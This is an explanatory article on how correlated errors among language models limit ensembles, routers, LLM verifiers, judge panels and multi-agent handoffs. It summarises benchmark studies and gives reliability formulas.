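$$\text{largest possible gain} = P(\text{best member wrong}) - P(\text{all members wrong})$$

If the best model gets 16% of questions wrong and every model gets the same 5% wrong, choosing among their answers can improve on the best model's accuracy by at most 11 percentage points. Those points come from the questions that the best model gets wrong and at least one other model gets right.

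Chen credits the limit to older work on combining classifiers. The limit doesn't apply to methods that build a new answer. The vote on chemical hazards, for example, counted each code separately, so it could produce a correct list from three incomplete ones. A model that reads several drafts and writes its own answer can also be right when every draft is wrong.

### Why comparing pairs is not enough

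Developers often judge the diversity of a pool of models by the correlation between each pair's errors. Chen proves that for three or more models, these correlations don't determine the co-failure rate.

Suppose that models A, B and C are each wrong on half of all questions, and that each pair is independent, so any two are both wrong on a quarter of questions. The share of questions on which all three are wrong can still range from zero to a quarter. Suppose the questions fall into four equal groups. The share is zero if all three models are right on the first group and a different model is the only one right on each of the others. It is a quarter if all three are wrong on the first group and a different model is the only one wrong on each of the others. If the three models are fully independent, all eight combinations of right and wrong are equally likely, so the share is an eighth.

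| Share of questions | Never all wrong | Fully independent | All wrong on a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model wrong | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Exactly one wrong | 0 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| Exactly two wrong | 3/4 | 3/8 | 0 |
| All three wrong | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Perfect selector is right | 100% | 87.5% | 75% |
| Majority vote is right | 25% | 50% | 75% |

In the first column, A and B are both wrong only on the questions that C alone gets right, which are a quarter of the total. In the last column, they are both wrong only on the questions that all three get wrong, which are also a quarter. Any statistic computed from pairs is therefore the same in all three columns.

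The bottom rows also show that a high ceiling doesn't make a vote work well. The pool whose models never all fail at once has the worst vote, because the one model that is right is usually outnumbered.

### What all the models missed

In the largest test, Chen ran 67 models on problems from MATH-500, a public set of competition mathematics. The models ranged from small open-weight ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and software compared each final answer with the answer key. Every model answered 330 of the problems, and no model got 17 of those right. The best single model was right on 83.6% of the 330. A perfect selector, which picks a correct answer whenever any model gives one, would have been right on 94.8%.

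To find out whether pairwise figures would have predicted this, Chen counted how often each pair of models was wrong together and fitted a Gaussian copula, a standard statistical tool, to the counts. The copula draws a score for each model on each question from a bell curve, with the scores correlated to match the pairwise counts, and records an error if the score falls below a threshold. It predicts that all 67 models would be wrong together on 2.3% of the problems, or about eight, which is less than half the real number. Chen had to lower the correlations slightly to make them consistent with one another, so the copula matches the pairwise counts only approximately, and this makes the prediction somewhat too low.

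A simpler version with one correlation for all pairs predicts 2.1%. The real rate is 2.5 times as high, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 3.4. The prediction is right for two models by construction, but for random groups from the pool, it underestimates the rate by more as the group grows. Chen attributes this to problems that every model fails, however large the group, which act like the common cause in the beta-factor model.

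An earlier version of Chen's analysis exaggerated the gap between the predicted and real rates because it used the ordinary correlation between right-or-wrong results as if it were the correlation between the underlying scores. That gave a prediction of 0.16%, and the real rate was 32 times higher.

Chen repeated the count on harder mathematics, competitive programming and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

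| Test | Models | Questions | Missed by every model | Co-failure rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 330 | 17 | 5.2% (3.0–8.1%) |
| Harder mathematics | 67 | 298 | 13 | 4.4% (2.3–7.3%) |
| Programming | 18 | 63 | 5 | 7.9% (2.6–17.6%) |
| Science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | 0% (0–3%) |
| Science, free response | 18 | 79 | 10 | 12.7% (6.2–22.0%) |

The intervals are wide because so few joint failures occurred. Chen suggests using the lower end of the interval to rule out combining models before anyone trains a router. For MATH-500 the lower end is 3.0%, so the ceiling could be as high as 97.0% and the possible gain as large as 13.4 points, which rules out very little. The method is more useful when the best model is already close to the ceiling.

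The two science rows use the same set of questions, with and without answer options. Removing the options made the questions harder, and average accuracy fell from 66% to 51% among the 11 models that took both versions. Removing them also eliminated lucky guesses, which had made it unlikely that every model would miss a question. Chen concludes that the format of a question matters more than its subject. The comparison probably overstates the effect of format somewhat, because the multiple-choice pool had 52 models and the free-response pool only 18, and all the models in a larger pool are less likely to miss the same question. But Chen also left out questions without a complete set of answers, which biases the comparison in the other direction because the free-response questions left out were harder.

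### Unanimous errors and wrong answer keys

A wrong answer key is a common cause. If the key has 12 and the correct answer is 15, every model that answers 15 counts as wrong. Nine such problems among the 330 would explain the whole difference between the 17 joint failures in mathematics and the eight predicted from pairs.

For MATH-500, however, the test conditions look like a bigger problem than the answer key. Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* lists a score of 99.4% for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, or about three misses in 500 problems. If Artificial Analysis used the same key, GPT-5 must have matched it on at least 14 of Chen's 17. Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026) lists GPT-5 at only 96.0% and the leader, Gemini 3 Pro, at 96.4%. Even Gemini 3 Pro's score means 18 misses, enough to include all 17.

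Both sets of scores are far above the 83.6% of the best model in Chen's pool, although the pool includes newer models from the same companies. Even if all of Gemini 3 Pro's misses were among Chen's 330 problems, it would have scored 94.5% on them. Chen left out reasoning variants of the models and graded by automatically matching final answers, and both choices probably lowered the scores. An earlier version of the grading software had misjudged one model's accuracy by 26 points. The 5.2% co-failure rate therefore applies to this pool under these conditions, and current models with reasoning switched on may be able to solve many of the 17 problems.

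Chen checked the programming problems more carefully, keeping only those where a known correct program passed the same tests, so faulty tests probably don't explain the five joint failures. For the free-response science questions, five language models judged each answer by majority vote. The number of joint failures would rise from 10 to 19 if all five judges had to accept an answer, and fall to 3 if only one had to.

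Examining unanimous failures one by one can help show whether models share a weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) examines the five of its 305 multiple-choice questions that all 15 models missed. In two, the right option was "both" or "none", which models tended to avoid. A third asked about a resolution that the prompt didn't include, a fourth was ambiguous, and the fifth depended on contested legal doctrine. So at most two or three of the five clearly show a shared weakness.

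In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) audited the answer key for 529 estimation questions. They flagged the 29 questions (5.5%) on which the models broadly agreed with one another but differed from the key by a factor of about 30 or more. They could check four of these independently, and the models were right on all four. Most of the others were badly posed.

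Removing the 29 questions lowered the models' average shared error by only 5.3%, so faulty answer keys explain little of that study's result. The same rate of faults, 5.5%, could ruin an estimate of the co-failure rate, because it is slightly higher than the share of mathematics problems that all 67 models missed.

### What real selectors achieve

Chen tested four routers on a pool of 15 models and an easier mix of questions. The best single model scored 92.3% and a perfect selector would have scored 96.7%, so a router could gain at most 4.4 points. One router, which learned from the wording of the questions, scored 90.6% on held-out questions, compared with 90.1% for the best single model. This improvement was 9% of the possible gain, with an interval from −67% to 50%. Two others did worse than always using the best single model. The fourth, GPT-5-mini, read a summary of each model's strengths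 and picked the same model, the best single one, for every question.

These results come from a test with little room for improvement. Chen could not train routers on the 67-model pool, because the saved data did not include the prompts.

*LLMRouterBench* (2026) gave routers more room, with 33 models and 21 datasets. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) quotes these averages from it:

| Method | Average score |
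|---|---|
| RouterDC, a trained router | 61.3 |
| Best single model | 68.0 |
| Avengers, the best router | 71.9 |
| Best model for each dataset, chosen with hindsight | 73.1 |
| Perfect selector | 91.6 |

The best router gained 3.9 of the 23.6 points available. Using the best model for each dataset would have gained 5.1. Routers can apparently learn which models suit which kinds of question, but they learn much less about which model will be right on a particular question. According to *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, *The Routing Plateau* reached a similar conclusion after testing 21 routers.

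Votes have the advantage of using the models' answers, but they can be less accurate than the group's best model. Chen tested all 455 groups of three from the 15-model pool. On average, the vote was less accurate than the group's best model by 10 points on a hard test and 2 points on the easier mix.

In the Colombian law test, a vote among all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the multiple-choice questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the correct answer is present among the models' answers, but that no rule for combining them can recover it without supervision.

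The 98.4% is weak evidence for this. If fifteen models guessed independently at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of questions. A perfect selector gets credit for every lucky guess, so on multiple-choice tests the gap to its score greatly overstates how much a better selector could gain.

The vote also did better than the comparison with Gemini suggests. It beat all but four of the 15 models, whose average accuracy was 74.6%. Manrique and colleagues blame shared errors for the shortfall, but differences in model quality probably contributed too, because the weakest model, at 57.7%, counted as much as Gemini in the vote. They didn't report a weighted vote or one limited to the four best models.

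### Agreeing on the same wrong answer

A correct minority can win a vote if the wrong answers are scattered, so the result depends both on how often models are wrong together and on whether they make the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, Helm, with results for 71 models, and one run by HuggingFace, with results for 349.

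When two models on Helm were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On HuggingFace, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. One pair on Helm, from Google and Writer, agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

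More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even if they came from different companies. On Helm, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average are expected to agree about 13 percentage points more often when both are wrong, while having the same developer adds only 2 points. On HuggingFace, the same difference in accuracy adds 5 points, less than having the same developer (7 points) or the same underlying architecture (8 points).

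Part of this agreement may not come from similarity between the models. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even dissimilar models would agree on wrong answers more often than if they chose at random. Errors in the answer key would also make accurate models look alike, because their agreement on the correct answer would count as a shared mistake.

These percentages don't measure how often models fail together, because two models could make the same mistake every time they were both wrong, yet rarely both be wrong. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) measures joint failure for three models, each about 82% accurate, that decide how bets on real events turned out. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time; independent errors would have made that about 18%. A majority vote of the three fell short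 of the 91% accuracy that independence would give, typically because the retrieved evidence was ambiguous, incomplete or misleading.

### Averaging estimates and forecasts

Averaging numerical answers avoids the ceiling. If one model estimates 10 and another 1,000, the geometric mean is 100, which may be right even though both models are wrong. But averaging helps only if some estimates are too high and others too low.

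Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this with 15 open-weight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, measuring each error in powers of ten. Teams of 30 answers from the same model had a median error only 1.7% lower than a single answer. If the errors had been equally likely to fall on either side of the true value on each question, the reduction would have been 74–79%. In practice, a model's answers to a question cluster around the same wrong value. For the median model, 90.6% of the variance in its errors was common to all its answers to a question. If ρ is this shared fraction, *N* answers are worth only

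$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ρ = 0.906, thirty answers are worth 1.10.

Mixing models helped more. A team of five models of similar accuracy had an error 6.6% lower than the average for teams that each used only one of those models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures the researchers tried was significantly better than a team that used only gpt-oss-20b, the most accurate model. The models tended to err in the same direction. All 15 models overestimated quantities below a million and underestimated those above a billion. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning modes, so larger models that reason at length might behave differently.

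A high correlation between models' errors needs careful interpretation, as forecasts of yes-or-no events show. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three work as "a single oracle with noise".

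Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. All three models face the same outcome, so this definition makes their errors correlate even if the forecasts have nothing in common. If half the questions resolve as yes and two forecasters pick probabilities uniformly at random, their errors have a correlation of

$$\frac{1/4}{1/4 + 1/12} = 0.75$$

where 1/4 is the variance of the outcome and 1/12 that of each forecast. The 0.77 does suggest that averaging the three forecasts would reduce the error only a little. It doesn't show that the models share the same faults. Comparing their forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't would be a better test. Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions for this reason, though leaving them out barely changed the correlation.

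### When combining does help

Combining works best for models of similar accuracy that make different mistakes. Chen took six models that scored between 74% and 86.5% on a broad multiple-choice test and compared three answers from different models with three answers from the best model. The mixed group was 2.7 points more accurate on average and was ahead in all 60 random divisions of the data, by 1 to 5 points. On MATH-500 the advantage was 2.0 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

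A vote can also make sense when nobody knows which model is best for the task. In the law test, choosing one of the 15 models at random would have given an expected accuracy of 74.6%, almost ten points less than the vote. A team with enough graded questions to identify the best model no longer has this reason to vote.

The largest gains from combining models should come on tasks where the answers can be checked. In Chen's programming test, the best of the 18 models solved 82.5% of the problems, and 92.1% were solved by at least one model. A team with reliable tests could run every model's program and keep one that passed, which would capture most of that difference without predicting which model would succeed. With weaker tests, the gain would depend on how often they accepted a wrong program.

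## A verifier that misses the errors its generator makes

When answers can be checked, a generator can keep producing them until a verifier accepts one. The attempts are redundant, because one correct answer is enough. But every answer passes through the verifier, so the system depends on it. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer, the loop stops and the system returns that answer with no sign of an error. The verifier is most likely to do this when it is the same model as the generator, or a similar one, because the two then tend to make the same mistakes.

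### Retrying until an answer passes

Suppose that each attempt is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. With a perfect verifier, the formula for backups gives *n* attempts a success probability of

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

As a generator produces more answers to a task it can sometimes solve, the chance that at least one is correct rises towards 100%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) describes the appeal of generating answers until one is correct, but notes that coding and reasoning tasks often have only imperfect verifiers. Unit tests run a program on a few chosen inputs, so they pass some wrong programs. Language models acting as judges also pass some.

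Let the verifier accept a correct answer with probability *t* and a wrong one with probability *f*. Each attempt then ends the loop correctly with probability *a* = *tp* and wrongly with probability *b* = *f*(1 − *p*). Within *n* attempts, the loop returns a correct answer with probability

$$\frac{a}{a+b}\left(1-(1-a-b)^n\right)$$

The part in brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts anything at all, which more attempts increase. The fraction in front is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and more attempts don't change it. For tests that accept 90% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones, the results are:

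| Attempts allowed | Generator right 30% of the time: perfect verifier | Same generator: imperfect verifier | Generator right 5% of the time: perfect verifier | Same generator: imperfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 5% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 66% | 57% | 14% | 12% |
| 10 | 97% | 78% | 40% | 25% |
| No limit | 100% | 79% | 100% | 32% |

False acceptance is most harmful on hard problems, which also need the most retries. When the generator is right 5% of the time, the tests check 19 wrong programs for every correct one, and a loop with no retry limit returns a wrong program 68% of the time.

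*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves that false acceptance can lower the success rate by at most the number of attempts times the false-acceptance rate. A verifier that accepts 1% of wrong answers therefore lowers it by at most three percentage points over three attempts, so a few retries work almost as well as they would with a verifier that accepted none.

Catching an error is also of little use if the generator can't fix it. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), replacing every answer a detector flagged with a new attempt increased the number of correct answers by only eight. When further tests were used to choose between the old and new answers, the gain was 15, which raised accuracy from 27.8% to 29.0%.

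### Checking answers about medical images

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, measured how well models check their own answers to questions about medical images, such as which organ a scan shows or which side an abnormality is on. They tested six open-weight models that read both images and text on five sets of questions. Each model answered a question and then, in a fresh conversation that included the image, judged whether that answer was correct. A separate language model graded the answers against reference answers, and a human expert agreed with it on 98 of 100 sampled cases.

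On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. The paper's comparison of checking methods, which puts false acceptance slightly higher, at 72.9%, implies that they accepted only 84% of correct answers, so acceptance is weak evidence that an answer is correct. The models initially answered 41.2% of questions correctly, and at these rates about 45% of the answers they accepted would be correct. If all questions were equally hard, unlimited retries would raise accuracy by only about four points.

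Jin and colleagues also had the model revise its answers over five rounds, using its own verdicts and explanations as feedback. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. Depending on the question set, when the initial answer was wrong, the model ended up accepting a wrong answer 67–96% of the time and corrected the error only 1.5–5.9% of the time.

### Whose errors does a model accept?

A lenient verifier would accept many wrong answers from any source. To test whether the models were especially lenient towards their own wrong answers, Jin and colleagues collected 20,394 such answers from the six models and had every model judge all of them, which gave 122,364 verdicts. The prompt did not reveal which model had written an answer.

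The statistical analysis adjusted for differences in how lenient the verifiers were and how plausible each generator's errors were. It estimated how many times higher the odds of accepting a wrong answer were when the verifier had written it (the odds ratio). The last column converts this ratio into the percentage of its own errors that a verifier would accept if it accepted half of the comparable errors by other models.

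| Verifier | Odds ratio for its own errors (95% interval) | Own errors accepted, if it accepts 50% of others' |
|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 (2.06–2.62) | 70% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 (2.11–2.67) | 70% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 (2.81–3.58) | 76% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 (3.63–5.25) | 81% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 (4.68–6.19) | 84% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 (7.37–9.87) | 90% |

All six models accepted their own errors more readily, so a team with two equally strict models should have each one check the other's answers. The odds ratios don't show how many errors would still go undetected.

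Jin and colleagues conclude that a model's general preference for its own answers can't fully explain why it misses its own errors. In a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, models were on average 10.5 percentage points more likely to accept their own correct answers than other models' correct answers, and 17.6 points more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers. This evidence is fairly thin, because much of the 7.1-point difference between those gaps comes from Gemma-4-E4B. Without that model, the average difference is 3.3 points.

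Another explanation is that checking an answer to such a question means answering the question again. A person can check a proposed solution to an equation by substituting it, without solving the equation, but checking which side an abnormality is on requires repeating the examination of the image that produced the first answer. When the researchers hid the wrong answer and asked the model to start over, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it in 79% of cases.

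All six models are small, with roughly four to eight billion parameters, and they have trouble with medical images. In a sample that also included everyday images, five models accepted wrong answers about medical images 22–34 percentage points more often than wrong answers about everyday ones. The problem also occurs outside medicine. In a study cited by Jiangang Han, Ken Tsui found that 14 open models missed 64.5% of their own errors when checking their own work, even though they caught the same errors when someone else presented them.

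### Why later checks catch fewer errors

An obvious remedy is to check each answer several times and accept it only if it passes every check. If a verifier accepts 30% of wrong answers and its verdicts are independent, 0.3⁵ = 0.24% of wrong answers pass five checks. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) calculates what happens when some wrong answers are more convincing than others.

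Suppose a verifier checks 100 wrong answers three times, discarding the ones it rejects each time. Half are clumsy, and it accepts each of these 10% of the time, while the other half are convincing, and it accepts each of these 50% of the time. The first check lets through 5 clumsy answers and 25 convincing ones, or 30% of the total. Most of the remaining answers are convincing, so the second check lets through 43% of them and the third 48%. About 6 wrong answers remain after three checks, compared with 2.7 if the verifier accepted every wrong answer 30% of the time.

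In general, let α be the probability that the verifier accepts a particular wrong answer. That answer passes *k* checks with probability α<sup>*k*</sup>. If the generator is right with probability $p_0$ and the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

$$r_k = \frac{p_0}{p_0+(1-p_0)\,E[\alpha^k]}$$

where E[α<sup>*k*</sup>] is the average over all the generator's wrong answers. If α is the same for all of them, this gives the independent result. If α varies, more errors survive, just as separately written programs fail together more often when some inputs are harder than others.

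Han's main example starts from 50% correct answers and a mean false-acceptance rate of 30%. It assumes a correlation of 0.3 between two verdicts on the same wrong answer, with α following a beta distribution (a standard family of curves, unrelated to the beta-factor model). These assumptions give:

| Check | Wrong answers reaching this check that it accepts | Reliability after this check | Reliability if verdicts were independent |
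|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30% | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2nd | 51% | 86.7% | 91.7% |
| 3rd | 62% | 91.3% | 97.4% |
| 5th | 74% | 95.3% | 99.8% |
| 10th | 86% | 98.2% | 99.9994% |

After five checks, 4.7% of accepted answers are wrong, about twenty times the 0.24% expected if the verdicts were independent. The difference matters more when an agent's task is a chain of steps that each go through such a loop. According to *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026), a chain's chance of failure follows directly from the share of accepted steps that are wrong. If errors are independent from step to step, a 20-step chain would fail 62% of the time with correlated verdicts and 5% of the time with independent ones.

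Reliability in this example still approaches 100%, because the verifier has some chance of catching every error. If it always accepts certain errors, reliability has a ceiling. With a share *c* of wrong answers that always pass, the ceiling is

$$r_\infty = \frac{p_0}{p_0+(1-p_0)\,c}$$

If the generator is right half the time and 10% of its errors always pass, no number of checks can raise reliability above 90.9%. This is like a common-cause failure, because the same blind spot makes every check miss these errors.

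Han's evidence comes from calculations and simulated data, not from a real generator and verifier. The 30% and the 0.3 are illustrative assumptions, and Jin and colleagues' verifiers were far more lenient. The theory also assumes that all the checks have the same chance of accepting a given answer, which suits repeated calls to one model better than calls to several models.

A team can measure the correlation in its own system by collecting the generator's wrong answers and asking the verifier for at least two verdicts on each. Errors written by people or other models would give a misleading figure, because the verifier may catch those more easily. The ceiling is much harder to measure. In Han's simulations, five verdicts per answer were hardly enough to distinguish errors that always pass from errors that pass 97% of the time, but fifty were enough.

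### When more checks make the result worse

Real verifiers also reject correct answers, for example because a program is written in an unusual style. Han's second example keeps the same wrong answers but uses a verifier that accepts correct answers 67% of the time on average. If the checks were independent, reliability would approach 100% as their number grew. In Han's calculation, it peaks at 78.7% after five checks and falls to 62.3% after twenty.

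Each check rejects some correct answers as well as wrong ones. The first check accepts 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. By the sixth, the remaining wrong answers are so convincing that the check accepts 78% of them, compared with 76% of the remaining correct ones. From then on, each check removes a larger share of the correct answers than of the wrong ones, so repeating a check that was helpful at first can become harmful.

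A retry loop can still suffer this loss of reliability, because each new attempt can be wrong too. Han suggests otherwise, on the grounds that rejecting a correct answer only leads to another attempt. But in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, the share of wrong answers among those a loop accepts depends on how often correct answers pass all the checks, so rejecting more correct answers makes the accepted ones less reliable. It also means the loop needs more attempts and checks. In Han's example, only 18% of correct answers pass all five checks. By the formulas in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, a loop that ran all five checks every time would then need about nine attempts and 43 checks per accepted answer.

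A new attempt may also be wrongly rejected for the same reason. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, studied a training method in which a model writes eight answers to each mathematics question and software compares them with a reference answer. The software may fail to recognise a correct answer in an unexpected form, such as a fraction or an interval, and the other seven answers often have the same form. Across almost 25,000 questions, the correlation between the software's errors on answers to the same question was 0.53. By the formula for correlated answers used in the previous section, eight such answers are equivalent to only 1.7 independent ones. Differences in difficulty between questions may explain part of the correlation, and Xin doesn't separate their effect from that of shared form. The result shows that a verifier's errors can be correlated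 even when the verifier isn't a language model.

### Nine judges worth two votes

A team can have several different models vote on whether an answer is good, instead of running one verifier repeatedly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, from seven companies. In the main test, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 people had chosen.

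The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth

$$\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} = 2.18$$

independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs. That is better than the average judge, at 67.5%, but less than the 75% or so that a vote among just three independent judges of average quality would reach. The best single judge scored 71.8%. On three other tests, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points.

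Unanimous verdicts were also much less reliable than they looked. All nine judges chose the same label for 319 pairs, and 29 of those labels (9.1%) were wrong. Kohli calculates that about 0.02% would have been wrong if the judges had been independent.

Some of these errors may be matters of opinion, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, but that can't explain the whole result. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. On a test of choosing the better of two replies, with fixed answers, they were equivalent to 1.99.

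Kohli attributes only 7% of the panel's shortfall to some pairs being harder than others. This figure probably understates the role of difficulty, because the study measures difficulty by how much people disagreed, and a pair can be easy for people but hard for models.

Judges from the same company had only slightly more correlated errors than judges from different companies. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) is often cited for the finding that a model's errors correlate with those of a judge from the same family. Kohli's results suggest that the correlation between families can be almost as large.

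### Giving the same model something new to check

A different verifier is not always available. The generator may already be the strongest model a team can use, and a weaker model could miss even more errors. The generator can still be a useful verifier of its own output if it gets a narrower question or new evidence.

Jin and colleagues tried the narrower question in a method called MirageCheck. If the model accepts its own answer, it answers the original question again without seeing the first answer. It then writes a neutral question about the image that would distinguish between the two answers. A fresh call uses the image to answer only that question, without seeing either earlier answer. A final call decides which of the two answers this observation supports, without being told which came first. MirageCheck keeps the original answer only if the observation supports it.

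This reduced false acceptance from 72.9% to 39.5%. It also lowered the share of correct answers the model accepted, from 84% to about 62%. The trade was still worthwhile, since about 52% of accepted answers would now be correct instead of 45%. In the five-round loop, the better check kept accuracy at 41.3% instead of letting it fall to 38.6%, but didn't raise it.

Small models may be unable to go much further. In another test, the researchers asked whether a marked region was in the left or right half of an image, or in the upper or lower half, and gave the verifiers the coordinate that determined the answer. Only 60% of the readable verdicts were correct, compared with 55% without the coordinate.

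Stronger models gain more when they can look things up. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 on long office tasks, such as writing a report or completing a spreadsheet from a folder of files. The model attempts each task ten times, then compares the attempts in two separate conversations. In one, it looks for evidence in the files to settle claims on which the attempts differ. In the other, it tries to disprove claims on which all ten agree. In a third conversation, it uses the findings to choose the best attempt and correct it.

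Suppose that some attempts give a company's revenue as 100 million and others as 120 million. The first conversation might reveal that the lower figure comes from a draft and the higher one from the final report. If every attempt gives the figure in dollars, the second conversation might reveal that the source uses euros. A vote could not correct the currency and might well result in the draft's figure.

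On one set of professional tasks, 34% of the claims on which all ten of Opus 4.8's attempts agreed were wrong. Where the attempts differed, at least one was right 74% of the time, but the most common version was right only 47% of the time.

| Method, using the same ten attempts | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average single attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote | 47.5 | 50.4 |
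| Same model with access to the files, choosing and revising an attempt | 50.7 | 53.1 |
| VeriHarness, choosing and revising an attempt | 53.4 | 56.1 |

The scores are averages over five benchmarks. About half of the improvement over a single attempt comes from access to the files, and the rest comes from dividing the claims into disputed and agreed ones and from using a written library of things to check. The study's roughly 26,000 attempts cost more than $100,000, or about $4 each, so ten attempts at a task cost around $40 before any checking.

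Language models did much of the grading, so the graders could make the same errors as the system. On one benchmark, Opus 4.8 graded work that it had also produced and checked. The graders had scoring guides that the verifier never saw, which reduces the risk. The spreadsheet benchmark avoids this risk by comparing the finished workbook with a reference, cell by cell, and VeriHarness still gained 4.9 points there with Gemini and 4.2 with Opus.

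VeriHarness works mainly by resolving disagreements. Zhang and colleagues grouped Opus 4.8's professional tasks by whether the ten attempts gave the same answer. The chosen attempt scored 6.1 points above the average attempt where the answers differed, and 0.6 points above it where they agreed. Choosing can't help much when all the attempts are alike, but the search for shared errors also missed many of them. In about 70% of the shared errors that remained, the model had checked a correct intermediate result, but the mistake was in a later step.

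To improve the search, the researchers gave the model the graders' verdicts on its past failures and had it write new checking instructions. On tasks the model had not learned from, adding these instructions to the human-written library raised scores by 6.8 points on the professional tasks and 3.7 on the spreadsheets. On both benchmarks, the new instructions included a warning that a recalculation matching all ten attempts does not confirm they are right.

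## Two agents built on the same model

Shared errors also matter when agents do different jobs. Designers often build several agents on one model, give each its own prompt, and feed one agent's output to the next. In the preprint *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measured how often two such agents fail on the same task and what changes when the second agent runs on a different model.

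### Eighteen thousand handoffs

Each task was a short piece of work for a shop or a financial firm, such as adding up an order, applying a refund policy or checking a payment against a limit. The first agent did its part and handed its output to the second. Ordinary code then checked whether each agent had met all the strict requirements of its job. No language model scored the work, so a model judge's mistakes couldn't make the two agents look more alike than they were.

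The first agent always ran on mistral-small-24b. The second ran on each of three models for 6,000 tasks: mistral-small-24b, ministral-8b (a smaller model from the same company), and Google's gemma-3-12b-it.

When both agents used the same model, the first failed on 39.4% of tasks and the second on 37.2%. The table compares the actual results with those expected if the agents had failed independently.

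| Outcome | If failures were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents fail | 14.6% | 36.3% |
| Exactly one fails | 47.3% | 4.0% |
| Both succeed | 38.1% | 59.7% |
| At least one succeeds | 85.4% | 63.7% |

Both agents had to succeed in this test, so the overlap helped. The pair succeeded on about 60% of tasks instead of the predicted 38%.

The last row is calculated from the same counts, and the researchers did not test it as a design. If one successful agent had been enough, the pair would have succeeded on about 64% of tasks, compared with 85% if the agents' failures had been independent. The second agent would have added 3 percentage points to the first agent's 60.6%, instead of 25. A real backup would start from the original request rather than from the first agent's output, so its failures might overlap somewhat less.

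Voting also loses most of its benefit when copies fail on the same tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues consider three copies of a model that each succeed on 61% of tasks. A majority vote would fail on 34% of tasks if the copies were independent. With one pattern of shared failures that fits their measurements, it would fail on about 37%, compared with 39% for a single copy.

Agreement between such agents is also weak evidence that they are right. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that when agents share a model, a common error can look just like confirmation. In the handoff test, the two agents succeeded together or failed together on 96% of tasks. They were right on 62% of those, barely more than the 61% of all tasks that the first agent got right. Independent agents with the same failure rates would have been right on 72% of the tasks where they succeeded or failed together. Two failing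 agents may give different wrong answers, though, so seeing them give the same answer would be somewhat stronger evidence than these figures suggest.

### Shared weaknesses and passed-on errors

In a handoff, the second agent may fail because it shares the first agent's weakness or because the first gave it bad material. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers ran smaller tests in which two or three agents did the same task without seeing one another's output. Agents built on the same model again failed together more often than agents built on different models.

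In the test with three agents, two always ran on mistral-small-24b. When at least one of these two failed, both failed in 83–85% of cases, not far below the 90% in the handoff. Most of the overlap therefore doesn't depend on one agent passing an error to the other.

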